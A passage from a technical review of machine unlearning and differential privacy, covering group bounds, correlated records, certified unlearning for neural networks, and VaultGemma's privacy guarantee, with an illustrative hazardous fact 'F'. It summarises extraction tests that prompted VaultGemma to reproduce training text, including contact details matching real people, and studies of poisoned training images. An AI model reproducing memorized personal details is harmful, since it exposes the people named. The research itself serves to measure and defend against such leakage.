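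Pages about F could easily create this situation. Suppose that one corpus has 15 pages about F, another has the same 15 plus 25 more, and both produce the same model, which outputs F. After the 15 pages are deleted, the reference model for the first corpus does not output F, but the one for the second does. A procedure that uses only the trained model and the 15 pages cannot determine which reference model to match. Several common unlearning methods, which use gradient ascent to raise the model's error on the unwanted text, are forget-only or nearly so. Differentially private training avoids the problem only for groups of records small enough that every reference model stays close to the trained one.

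### Bounds for particular records

Deletion capacity and the batch formula both have to hold for the worst possible records. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) worked out how hard particular records are to remove. In their theory, the developer trains with noisy gradient descent and unlearns by continuing the noisy training on the retained data. Each record has a *privacy loss*, calculated from the length of its gradient during training. This loss bounds the Rényi divergence between the distributions of models trained with and without the record. The number of unlearning steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the loss.

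One study estimated the losses of CIFAR-10 images from 35 checkpoints of a single training run, then used them to form five sets of 1,000 images, from lowest loss to highest. It continued training an image network without each set in turn, and measured how long the network took to come within 5 per cent of a retrained model on measures such as accuracy on the deleted images. Sets with a higher average loss took longer, both with added noise and with ordinary training.

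An average of single-record losses is a useful prediction, but it does not bound the effect of removing 1,000 records together. To estimate that effect, Sepahvand and colleagues used an existing group analysis, which compares gradients from random batches of the full data with gradients from batches of the retained data. The estimates were the same for all five sets, even though the sets needed different numbers of steps. Another published group bound is problematic because it has to raise the order α of the Rényi divergence with every deleted record, and for Gaussian distributions the divergence grows in proportion to α. Sepahvand and colleagues conclude that current theory for groups is too loose to capture what they observed, and they call a tight analysis an open problem.

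The single-record ranking could mislead a developer who wants to remove F. Each page looks easy to delete if its gradient is short, but the 40 pages together may still account for everything the model learned about F. A bound for the group would have to reflect this combined effect, and the available one could not even separate easy sets of images from hard ones.

### Certificates for neural networks

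A neural network's loss has many minima, so a Newton step has no unique target, and Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as unsupported. As a partial workaround, they trained a network with differential privacy, used it only to extract features, and applied their mechanism to a linear classifier on top. The total epsilon is the sum of the network's and the classifier's. On a task of reading house numbers, with a total epsilon of about 0.1 and support for ten removals, this reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 22.7 per cent for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. To support ten removals, they had to train the feature-extracting network at a tenth of its target epsilon, because the linear group bound still applied to the features.

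Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, removed group size from the noise altogether. Their method has three stages.

1. Shrink the trained model's weight vector to a maximum length C₀.
2. Train on the retained data, limiting each gradient to length C₁ and adding Gaussian noise at every step, until the noise is sufficient for the guarantee.
3. Continue with ordinary training on the retained data to restore accuracy.

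After the first stage, any two models are at most 2C₀ apart, whether their training corpora differ by one record or by a tenth of their contents. The noise added later only has to hide that distance, so the same amount covers a forget set of any size. That amount depends on C₀, C₁, the learning rate and the number of noisy steps. Differentially private training needs a noise variance that grows at least with the square of the number of records to be forgotten. Koloskova and colleagues say elsewhere that the extra noise grows with the square root of that number, but their own formula gives a standard deviation at least proportional to the number itself.

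The guarantee does not depend on group size because the method treats everything in the trained model as suspect. In one CIFAR-10 run, the first 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero, and ordinary training then recovered it faster than starting from scratch. The method needed 23 passes over the data to reach 50 per cent accuracy, while full retraining needed 30. With certification limited to a small network on top of frozen features, the method reached 60 per cent accuracy on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training with a group bound stayed below 20 per cent accuracy, even with an epsilon of 50, compared with 1 for the new method.

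Other recent certificates still depend on the number of deletions. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) has a theorem for forgetting k records, with a separate step size for each. Its success criterion uses three parameters instead of the usual epsilon and delta, so its numbers are not comparable with those above. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) covers models that learn tasks in sequence. It corrects the weights with second derivatives, as Guo and colleagues do, and its error bound depends on the number of tasks deleted so far.

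### Where language models break the assumptions

The proofs for linear models assume a convex loss with a single minimum and a model trained to that minimum, but language models' losses have many minima, and developers usually stop training well before reaching any of them. Guo and colleagues' proof allows for a small error in reaching the minimum, but it still requires the minimum to be unique.

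The Hessian is also too large. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10^18 entries and would take about four exabytes just to store at four bytes each. Guo and colleagues already describe inverting the Hessian as an obstacle for their own method and suggest approximations.

Several certificates cover non-convex losses but require the loss to be smooth, and most of these need a known limit on how fast its slope can change. Koloskova and colleagues point out that developers can calculate this limit only for simple models. One earlier method uses noise that grows exponentially with this limit. Sepahvand and colleagues' theory makes the same kind of smoothness assumption and also requires noise during the original training.

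The method of Koloskova and colleagues avoids these conditions, but the number of parameters remains a problem, as they acknowledge. In the simplest version, which shrinks the weights and adds all the noise at once, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in 100,000 require noise of about 9.7 times C₀ in every coordinate. For their CIFAR-10 network of 20,000 parameters, the noise vector is about 1,400 times the maximum length of the weight vector. For a billion parameters, it is about 300,000 times that maximum. Spreading the noise over many training steps greatly reduces it, but its length still grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The largest networks they fully certified had 20,000 parameters.

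Certifying deletion only for a small network on top of a frozen one avoids the dimension problem, and it is sound when the frozen part was trained on public data that nobody will ask to delete. But a language model learns F from public web pages during pretraining, so F would be in the frozen part, which the certificate does not cover.

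## Correlated records and copies left in the data

The bounds so far depend on the number of records in a group, not on why the records are alike. Pages about F are alike because their authors used the same source or copied one another, so each page is evidence of what the others contain. Privacy researchers call such records correlated, and since at least 2011 they have disagreed about how much protection a single-record guarantee gives when records are correlated.

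### Ten people at one address

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) describes Bob, who lives with nine relatives. Either all ten have a highly contagious disease or none do. An observer asks how many people at Bob's address have the disease. One person's record can change that count by at most one, so the data holder adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε to satisfy ε-differential privacy.

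However, the true count can only be 0 or 10. The density of Laplace noise falls by a factor of e^ε with each unit of distance from the true value, so a noisy answer of 10 or more is e^(10ε) times as likely if the family has the disease as if it does not. The table shows how sure an observer who starts with even odds can become that Bob is ill.

| Epsilon | Bob's health unrelated to anyone else's | Whole family ill or well together |
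| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 73% | 99.995% |

The last column shows what the group lemma gives for ten records. The guarantee covers Bob's row in the table, though he may have read it as covering his health. Deleting that row before the count would hardly help him, because the count would then be 0 or 9 and the factor would be e^(9ε).

Kifer and Machanavajjhala conclude that no method can both give useful answers and limit what an attacker infers without assumptions about how the data arose. This is the "no free lunch" of their title. In another of their examples, Bob introduces Alice to Charlie on a social network, and the two form a link of their own. That link remains after the network deletes Bob and all his links, although it exists because of him.

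### What the repairs assume

Kifer and Machanavajjhala went on to propose Pufferfish, a framework in which the data holder states the assumptions openly. The holder specifies a set of secrets, the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions that could have generated the data. In *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016), each distribution stands for a belief that an adversary may hold, and the set as a whole controls how much correlation the guarantee allows for. A mechanism M is ε-Pufferfish private if, for every output w, every pair of secrets s and s′ and every distribution θ in the set,

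Pr(M(X) = w | s, θ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(X) = w | s′, θ)

The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, but the data X are now random too. When the secret changes from "Bob is ill" to "Bob is well", the likely health of his relatives also changes, and the noise has to hide both changes.

Suppose the ten relatives sleep in two rooms of five, and the disease spreads within a room but never between rooms. Bob's illness then moves the count by exactly 5, so noise with a scale of 5/ε is enough. The usual alternative, as *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) explains, is to treat a correlated group as a single entry, which here means a scale of 10/ε. Pufferfish halves the noise by using the data holder's knowledge of how the disease spreads. If the holder is wrong and the disease crosses between rooms, the count moves by 10 and the factor becomes e^(2ε).

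Dependent differential privacy, which Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal proposed in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable* (2016), requires similar knowledge. The data holder states how many records can depend on one another and gives each pair a coefficient between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (fully dependent). The noise grows with the sum of the coefficients. If each of Bob's nine relatives has a coefficient of 0.5 with him, the noise must cover 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 people. If every coefficient is 1, it must cover ten people, as in group privacy.

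Both repairs therefore add less noise only when someone can describe the correlations. According to the survey *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* (2020), Pufferfish can handle correlated data because the framework assumes the correlation is specified.

Whether ordinary differential privacy assumes anything about how the data is distributed depends on what counts as a secret, so two papers that describe it differently can both be correct. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) describes it as the special case with no such assumption, while *Private Graph Data Release* (2021) describes it as equivalent to Pufferfish when records are independent. If the secrets are whole databases that differ in one row, fixing the database fixes everyone's row, so correlations have no effect. If the secret is only Bob's health, his relatives' rows can still vary with it, and differential privacy and Pufferfish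 agree only if those rows carry no information about him.

### The causal reply

In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) trace the dispute to confusing correlation with causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a health survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so both of their answers carry information about her, and the survey's result may reveal more about her than ε suggests.

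Tschantz and colleagues contrast two ways of comparing the case where Ada's row is positive with the case where it is negative. An observer conditions on the row, looking only at cases where it happens to have a given value. When Ada's row is positive, Byron's is more likely to be positive too, so the difference in the output reflects both rows. An experimenter instead intervenes, changing Ada's row and leaving every other row, including Byron's, as it was. The probability of any given output then changes by at most a factor of e^ε. Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy is equivalent to this bound on interventions, provided the bound holds for every population the data could come from. Their proof doesn't assume that the rows are independent.

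Changing Ada's genes, by contrast, affects the output through both her row and Byron's, so the effect can be as large as 2ε. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, had informally made the same distinction between secrets *about* you and secrets *from* you, and the definition protects the second kind.

According to Tschantz and colleagues, everyone accepts that limiting what an observer can infer about a row is strictly harder than achieving differential privacy, and that the two are equivalent if the rows are independent or if the observer already knows all the rows but one. An observer who knows all the rows but one is often called a strong adversary, which is misleading. In Bob's house, someone who already knows that the nine relatives are ill learns nothing about Bob from the count, while someone who knows nothing about the family learns the most.

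When Cynthia Dwork introduced the term "differential privacy" in a 2006 paper, she warned that a harmful disclosure could still happen and that the definition only ensured that including a person's data would not cause it.

The causal reading seems to describe the definition more accurately, but it doesn't make Bob any safer. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a neural network that other researchers trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Even if those researchers had used differential privacy, anyone could still apply the model to a stranger's photograph. A person who objected to the study could do little by staying out of it, and would have to persuade others to stay out too.

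### Fact F under both readings

F corresponds to Ada's genes, and the 40 pages that state it correspond to the rows. Whether F was public knowledge when the developer collected the corpus affects the model through all 40 pages, so the effect can reach the group bound of 40ε. Both camps arrive at this number but disagree about whether it counts against differential privacy. That disagreement matters little to a regulator who wants to know whether the model can state F.

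Suppose F first appeared on one page and was then copied onto 24 others. If the first page had never existed, all 25 pages would be missing from the corpus, with an effect of up to 25ε. Deleting the first page now has an effect of at most ε, because the 24 copies have already been made and remain in the corpus.

Pufferfish could in principle express the regulator's concern directly, using the pair of secrets "the web pages state F" and "the web pages state a false variant of F in its place". A model that satisfied the condition with a small epsilon would output F about as often as the false variant, so its answers would be nearly useless to someone seeking F. However, each distribution in the framework must specify how many pages contain the fact, so the developer must again choose a group size in advance, though knowing how the pages are related could reduce the noise. If the developer allows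 for any number of pages, the set of distributions includes the case where every page states F. Hiding the difference then takes enough noise to hide the entire corpus, and the model learns nothing.

### Deleting 25 of the 40 pages

Even exact retraining can leave F in the model if some of the pages stay in the data, and how often the model still states F depends on how many remain. Suppose, for illustration, that each page gives a training run an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a model that states F, and that the model can't learn F any other way. The developer deletes some pages and retrains from scratch on the rest.

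| Pages deleted | Pages left | Epsilon of the removal | Runs in which the model states F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | – | 98.5% |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 95.8% |
| 25 | 15 | 0 | 79% |
| 36 | 4 | 0 | 34% |
| 39 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Deleting 25 of the 40 pages lowers the figure from 98.5 to 79 per cent, and every deletion in the table has a perfect certificate. The assumption of independent chances is crude. If a model needs several copies before it learns a fact, deleting most of the copies would help more than the table shows.

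A certified method that takes less compute would do no better. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero, between 77 and 81 per cent of its runs must produce a model that outputs F. Reducing that to 10 per cent, as a regulator would like, would violate the method's certificate.

The developer could instead look for further records to delete. Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026) study how to choose them in *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*. They argue that forgetting a record should include limiting what the remaining data reveal about it. They study the simplest version of the problem, a sequence of records that are each 0 or 1, where someone asks for the first to be forgotten. Each later record depends on the one before it, with publicly known probabilities. The data holder releases or hides each record, aiming to hide as few as possible while keeping the output at most e^ε times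 as likely under one value of the first record as under the other.

In their numerical example, a 1 follows a 0 with a probability of 1 per cent, and a 0 follows a 1 with a probability of 80 per cent. The second record is therefore 20 times as likely to be a 1 if the first was a 1 as it is if the first was a 0. It is only about 1.2 times as likely to be a 0 if the first was a 0 as it is if the first was a 1. Hiding just the 1s would not work, because every gap would then reveal a 1, so the holder must also hide some of the 0s. The influence of the first record fades along the sequence. Three steps on, even a 1 changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.6, and the holder can soon release everything that follows.

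For pages about F, the holder has neither of these advantages. Nobody knows the probability that one page states F given that another does, and the influence doesn't fade, because the fortieth page may explain F as fully as the first. Here too, removing the flagged record is often not enough if related records remain.

### Requests that respond to the model

Deletion requests can create correlations even among records that were originally independent. Chourasia and Shah (2023) point out in *Forget Unlearning* that people often ask for deletion because of something a published model revealed. Which records are deleted then depends on the model, and therefore on all the records used to train it.

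An example with a sum in place of a model shows how deletion can fail to hide a record when deletion requests depend on published results. The database is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}, and an adversary wants to know which. The data holder publishes the sum, which is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the sum is negative, the people with negative records ask for deletion, and otherwise those with positive records do. The holder deletes their records and recomputes the sum from scratch, getting 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Someone who sees only the new sum, and knows how people tend to react to the first one, can identify a deleted record even though the holder deleted it exactly as the standard requires.

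This also works over longer sequences of requests. Chourasia and Shah construct a procedure that satisfies the existing definition of unlearning for such requests with epsilon and delta both zero. An adversary who designs the requests can still use one model released after the deletion at step i to identify the deleted record with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3). This probability is above 99 per cent by the tenth step.

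Their own definition requires the model after deletion to be close to something that never depended on the deleted record or on requests that record influenced, rather than to a retrained model. To meet it, the procedure must also protect the records that stay. If a procedure has a deletion guarantee of ε₁ for requests fixed in advance, and differential privacy of ε₂ for the remaining records, its deletion guarantee is ε₁ + p·ε₂ when the requester has seen p earlier models. With ε₁ at 0.1, ε₂ at 0.5 and four published models, the total is 2.1. These are Rényi divergences, so they are not directly comparable with the ordinary epsilons above.

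Removing hazardous content is likely to involve deletion requests that depend on the model's own outputs. Testers ask a released model about a hazardous fact F, see how it phrases the answer, and search the corpus for pages with similar wording. Chourasia and Shah's remedy protects the identity of the deleted records, but the model can still learn F from pages the search missed.

### No known dependencies

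Most work on unlearning avoids these problems by assuming they don't arise. In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) explicitly assume "no known dependencies between forgotten and retained data". They say that all the literature on unlearning makes this assumption, often without mentioning it.

Their method puts the protection into the data before training:

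1. Make a protected copy of the training data, for example by adding noise to every attribute until each record satisfies differential privacy.
2. Train a base model on the protected copy.
3. Fine-tune the base model on the original data, and deploy the result.
4. When a deletion request arrives, discard the deployed model, go back to the base model, and fine-tune it on the retained original data only.

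The deleted records can then affect the new model only through the protected copy. The guarantee does not require the loss to be convex or smooth, a requirement that is the main obstacle for neural networks. The method also works for decision trees. When 5 per cent of the records were deleted from three tables of personal data, attacks that tried to tell whether a record had been in the training set did little better than guessing.

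The proof needs the assumption at the last step, where fine-tuning on the retained data must add no information about the deleted records. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues make the model's manager responsible for finding all of a person's data. The developer cannot be sure of finding every page that contains F, and if 15 remain, step 4 fine-tunes the model directly on F.

The base model may also be a problem. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues expect it to learn general patterns and miss the details of single records. A fact on 40 pages could well survive as a general pattern, so the model might already have learned F from the protected copy. Their experiments cannot settle this because they used tables and small images and chose the records to delete at random, which makes related records unlikely to fall systematically on opposite sides of the split.

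### Working from a partial list

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where a developer discovers that someone has tampered with part of the training data but can identify only some of the bad records. The goal is to remove the damage that all the bad records did to the model, including those nobody has found.

They tested this with image classifiers. In one kind of tampering, some training images carry a small added pattern and a wrong label, so the finished model gives the wrong label whenever the pattern appears. In another, the labels of two classes are mixed up. The researchers gave each unlearning method different shares of the tampered images and measured how much damage remained. Most methods needed most of the tampered images to succeed, and so did retraining from scratch without the identified images. The tampered images still in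 the data were enough for the model to learn the same fault again.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, an existing method, sometimes worked when only a small share of the images to be removed had been identified, though Goel and colleagues describe its success as limited. It estimates how much each parameter matters for the identified images and for the training data as a whole, then shrinks the parameters that matter disproportionately for the identified images. This also removes the effect of any unidentified images that rely on the same parameters.

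In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reported a stronger result for networks that learn from graphs, such as a web of linked papers. Records are correlated in this setting because the network passes information between connected records, so one bad record affects its neighbours. Their method removed most of the damage with as little as 5 per cent of the tampered records identified, and did better than retraining without the identified records.

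Under the usual kind of certificate, the more completely a method removes F beyond what retraining achieves, the larger, and so worse, its epsilon. In the example with 25 deleted pages, the retrained model states F in 79 per cent of runs. If a corrective method lowered that figure to 0.1 per cent, its epsilon as a removal of those 25 pages would be at least 6.7, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two figures.

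These experiments offer some hope for removing F. The tampered images all carried the same pattern, or the same confusion between two classes, so a few examples could reveal what the rest had in common, but pages that explain F in different words may share much less that a method can detect. The researchers had also done the tampering themselves, so they knew every bad record and could measure success. A developer with an incomplete list of pages can only test whether the model still states F, and failing to elicit F is weaker evidence of removal than a proof.

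## VaultGemma: a language model with a per-sequence guarantee

Google released VaultGemma on 12 September 2025. It published the privacy guarantee proved for the model's training and made the weights public, so outsiders can test what the model reproduces. The technical report *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has one billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

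### The training run

Google trained VaultGemma on the data mixture it had used for Gemma 2, an earlier family of models without a privacy guarantee. The mixture contains 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from English web pages, code and scientific articles. Google cut the text into about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, and each sequence is one record.

DP-SGD then ran for 100,000 rounds, with an average of about 518,000 sequences per batch. The batches are this large because the noise depends on the clipping limit, not on the number of gradients, so a larger batch makes the noise smaller relative to the combined signal. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google post also titled *VaultGemma*, advise developers who use differential privacy to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they otherwise would.

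Each sequence has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of being in a given round's batch, so the run uses it about four times over 100,000 rounds. The noise multiplier was 0.614, so each use of a sequence can push the parameters by up to 1.6 standard deviations of the noise in that direction. Someone who saw the parameters after every round, and knew which rounds used the sequence, could often detect it. The small epsilon depends on the observer not knowing which rounds those were.

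By the same numbers, enough repetition can overcome the noise. Suppose that every page about F pushes the parameters in the same direction by the full clipping limit, and that the step size never changes. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so over the whole run it adds up to about 194 clipping limits in that direction, however many pages there are. One page contributes about 4 limits, or 2 per cent of the noise. Forty pages contribute about 163, or 84 per cent, and 400 pages contribute more than eight times the noise. These contributions are upper bounds, because real pages don't all push the same way and they push less once the model has learned F.

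VaultGemma's guarantee for each sequence has an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10^(−10). The accounting compares the training data with the same data minus one sequence's contribution, so the epsilon is for removing a record, not swapping it. Delta is slightly larger than one over the number of sequences (about 0.8 × 10^(−10)), so it is not small by NIST's test. But unlike the procedure in NIST's example, DP-SGD does not publish whole records, and when its privacy loss exceeds epsilon, the excess is usually slight.

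### Packing and repeated documents

All sequences are the same length, so Google's software splits long documents across several sequences and packs several short ones into one. The guarantee therefore applies to each sequence rather than to each web page or fact. If a short page about F shares its sequence with a recipe and a news item, the guarantee covers all three together. A page of 3,000 tokens fills about three sequences, and if each part conveys F, that page alone is a group of three sequences.

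The software also repeats documents deliberately. It draws them from many source datasets and weights some more heavily than others, so a single document can enter the mixture up to seven times, though documents from most sources enter fewer than three times. The VaultGemma Team states that repeated sequences count as separate units for the guarantee. This is because DP-SGD samples and clips each copy separately, so seven copies can push the parameters seven times as far as one. To count them as one record, Google would have had to limit their combined contribution, for instance by clipping the gradients of all seven together.

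This repetition multiplies the size of the group for F. If each of the 40 pages is short and enters the mixture twice, the group has 80 records, and if all the pages come from the most heavily weighted sources, it has as many as 280. Deduplicating the source pages would reduce the 40 but would not undo the repetition, which happens afterwards. Searching for identical sequences would not reliably find the copies either, because packing can give each copy different neighbours or split it at a different point.

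### One sequence or many

Sinha and McKenna describe informally what the guarantee means for facts. If information about a fact occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", because its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on the sequence. If many sequences contain the information, VaultGemma can generally provide it.

The claim about a single sequence is too strong for some facts. With an epsilon of 2, one sequence can make an answer up to 7.4 times as likely. For a ten-digit phone number that a model could only guess, the probability stays negligible. But a model that would answer correctly in 10 per cent of runs without the sequence could do so in up to 74 per cent of runs with it. A hazardous fact that a model can partly work out from textbook chemistry is closer to the second case.

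The claim about many sequences describes an outcome that a regulator would want to prevent for F, but the guarantee is meant to work that way. Google chose the sequence as the unit of protection because it suited the training mixture. Sinha and McKenna write that per-user protection would be better where each piece of data clearly belongs to one person. Web pages about F don't meet that condition.

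### From one copy to eleven

Google published no guarantee for groups of sequences. The figures below come from applying the group lemma to the one pair of epsilon and delta that Google published. The table gives the group delta under both the common and the sharper forms of the lemma.

| Sequences in the group | Group epsilon | Group delta, common form | Group delta, sharper form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
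| 3 | 6 | 1.3 × 10^(−7) | 6.9 × 10^(−9) |
| 7 | 14 | 9 × 10^(−4) | 2.1 × 10^(−5) |
| 10 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 22 | above 1 | 0.06 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 | above 1 |

Repeated sampling can turn a single short document into seven sequences. The epsilon for seven sequences is 14, which allows the probability of an answer to rise by a factor of about 1.2 million. An answer that would appear once in a million runs without the document could therefore appear in every run with it. The common form of the bound guarantees nothing at 11 or more sequences, and the sharper form guarantees nothing at 13 or more. The 40 pages about F are well past both limits, even if each page enters the mixture only once.

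Tight accounting would give a smaller epsilon than this conversion, and perhaps a smaller one than the linear growth that Ganesh found. In his benchmark each record had a 1 in 100 chance of being in a batch, about 245 times the rate for VaultGemma. If a sequence appears seven times in VaultGemma's training data, the chance that any two copies land in the same batch during the whole run is only about 0.35 per cent. The tight epsilon for seven copies may therefore be well below 14.

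Better accounting cannot help if the model has learned the fact. Suppose VaultGemma's training procedure produces a model that states F in 90 per cent of runs with the pages and in 0.1 per cent of runs without them. The group epsilon is then at least 6.8, whatever the accounting method.

### Two extraction tests

The VaultGemma Team also tested whether the model repeats its training text. The team gave it the first 50 tokens of roughly a million training samples, spread evenly across the data sources, and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. A match was exact if every token agreed and approximate if the two differed by at most 10 per cent. VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization, while every non-private Gemma model in the comparison did. In the model card, Google calls this strong evidence that DP-SGD prevents the model from retaining individual training examples.

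Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, used the same kind of prompt on text they expected the model to have seen many times. They took 15,000 sequences from a benchmark that Google researchers had built from the Pile, an open 825-gigabyte collection of English text. They report that each sequence occurs at least five times in the Pile. Converting the text to VaultGemma's tokens left 14,460 sequences.

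| | Google's test | Diwan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | about 1 million samples from VaultGemma's own training data | 14,460 sequences from the Pile |
| Selection | spread evenly across sources | at least five occurrences in the Pile |
| Prompt and target | 50 tokens each | 50 tokens each |
| VaultGemma, exact match | none detected | 7.6% |
| VaultGemma, within 10 per cent | none detected | 12.7% |
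| Gemma 2 2B, exact match | not comparable | 10.9% |

Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. Finding nothing in a million random samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million, at which the model could complete about 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences. A random sample also consists mostly of text that occurs once or a few times, for which the guarantee is strongest, while Diwan and colleagues chose text for which it is weakest. They agree that Google's result is consistent with the guarantee.

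VaultGemma reproduced about 30 per cent fewer of the repeated sequences than Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture without differential privacy. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters, and larger models tend to memorize more, so its size may explain part of the gap. Llama 3.2 1B, a model of VaultGemma's size trained on different data, reproduced 10.7 per cent. With five attempts per prompt and some randomness in the answers, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 per cent and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6 per cent. When Diwan and colleagues lengthened the target to 75 tokens, VaultGemma still completed 4.3 per cent of the sequences exactly.

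### How far the 7.6 per cent can be trusted

The study is a short workshop paper, and Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data. They know how often a sequence occurs in the Pile, but not whether or how often it occurs in Google's 13 trillion tokens. Without those counts, nobody can use their results to plot memorization against the number of copies, which is the relevant comparison for the group bound.

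Sources disagree even on how often the benchmark's sequences appear in the Pile. Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, write that each sequence appears only once in the training set, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) says the same. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) supports Diwan and colleagues, reporting that the organisers collected the sequences, kept those with at least five copies, and then prompted GPT-Neo to see which ones it could complete. This account is more detailed, and the other may come from confusing a unique continuation with a single occurrence. The benchmark requires each 50-token prompt to have only one continuation in the Pile, but the prompt and its continuation can appear together more than once.

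The 7.6 per cent figure is also a poor estimate for ordinary text, because the benchmark includes only sequences that GPT-Neo could complete exactly when given a long enough prompt. *Training Data Extraction Challenge*, on Ecosyste.ms, reproduces the organisers' description of these examples as "somewhat easy-to-extract". The figure is therefore the share of GPT-Neo's memorized text that VaultGemma can also complete, and the share for all text that occurs five times is probably lower.

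Some of that text may also be easy to predict. A model can complete a software licence or a standard block of code because it has learned the pattern, even if it never saw that exact passage. Diwan and colleagues raise this problem about Google's samples, and it also applies to their own. The benchmark excludes text that repeats the same few tokens, but that doesn't remove boilerplate. A control set of equally predictable text, written after Google had collected its data, would show how much the model completes without memorizing.

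One example is hard to explain as prediction. VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that looks random, and produced the second half exactly. The chance of guessing 20 such characters is about 1 in 10^24. If only one training sequence had contained the hash, the guarantee would limit the chance of this completion to about one in nine billion, so the training data almost certainly contained several copies.

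Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts with common first names, such as the start of a sentence giving a person's phone number. In two cases, the details in the answer matched a real person they could find online. They do not treat this as calibrated evidence of memorization, which nobody can confirm without the training data. Contact details of people in public jobs often appear on many pages, so even if the model did learn these details in training, the per-sequence guarantee would not have prevented it.

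Both tests check whether the model reproduces a particular string of tokens, not whether it knows a fact. A model that could explain F in its own words but not reproduce the string would score zero on both. Extraction tests can show that repeated text gets past a per-sequence guarantee, but they cannot show that the guarantee has kept a fact out of the model.

### The cost in ability

The VaultGemma Team compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, which has the same number of parameters but no privacy guarantee, and with GPT-2, a model from 2019.

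| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |

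VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which tests recall of specific facts, and much less on benchmarks where the answer is in the question or follows from common sense. This pattern is expected from a method that limits how much a model learns from any one sequence. Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe and different data, so differential privacy doesn't account for the whole gap.

The TriviaQA score also shows that the model learned facts. Trained with an epsilon of 2 for every sequence, it answers about one question in nine correctly, nearly twice GPT-2's rate. Trivia questions tend to cover facts that many pages mention. The model could learn an equally widespread hazardous fact in the same way.

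Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured factual accuracy in longer text. They had each model write a Wikipedia article from its title, then used a second language model to split the result into single claims and check each one against the real article. On scientific topics, the average share of supported claims was 39.5 per cent for VaultGemma and 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. On AI topics, it was 43.2 and 51.9 per cent. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, scored 50.3 per cent on scientific topics and 49.4 per cent on AI. In a related part of the study, human judges often disagreed with the automatic verdicts, so the differences between models are more reliable than the exact scores.

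VaultGemma scored far higher than GPT-2 on AI articles (43.2 against 27.7 per cent) but about the same on science articles (39.5 against 39.1). All the science articles date from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have. The number of copies may explain why VaultGemma led only on AI articles, since the web has a great many pages about well-known AI products and fewer about specialised topics such as drug delivery through hair follicles. But GPT-2 could also have learned about the science topics from older pages, while many of the AI products didn't exist in 2019. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

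### Models since VaultGemma

VaultGemma still appears to be the main example of a language model trained privately from scratch. Ramesh and colleagues used it as their privately pretrained model in September 2026. In June, Sinha (2026) cited it as proof that differential privacy works at production scale in the talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, then turned to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* also promotes fine-tuning as a use for that software library, whose components Google used for VaultGemma.

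Private fine-tuning takes much less compute than training a private model from scratch, but its guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The VaultGemma Team warns that a model may have memorized sensitive text during pretraining, and that private fine-tuning does not erase it.

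## Deduplication of C4 and the Pile

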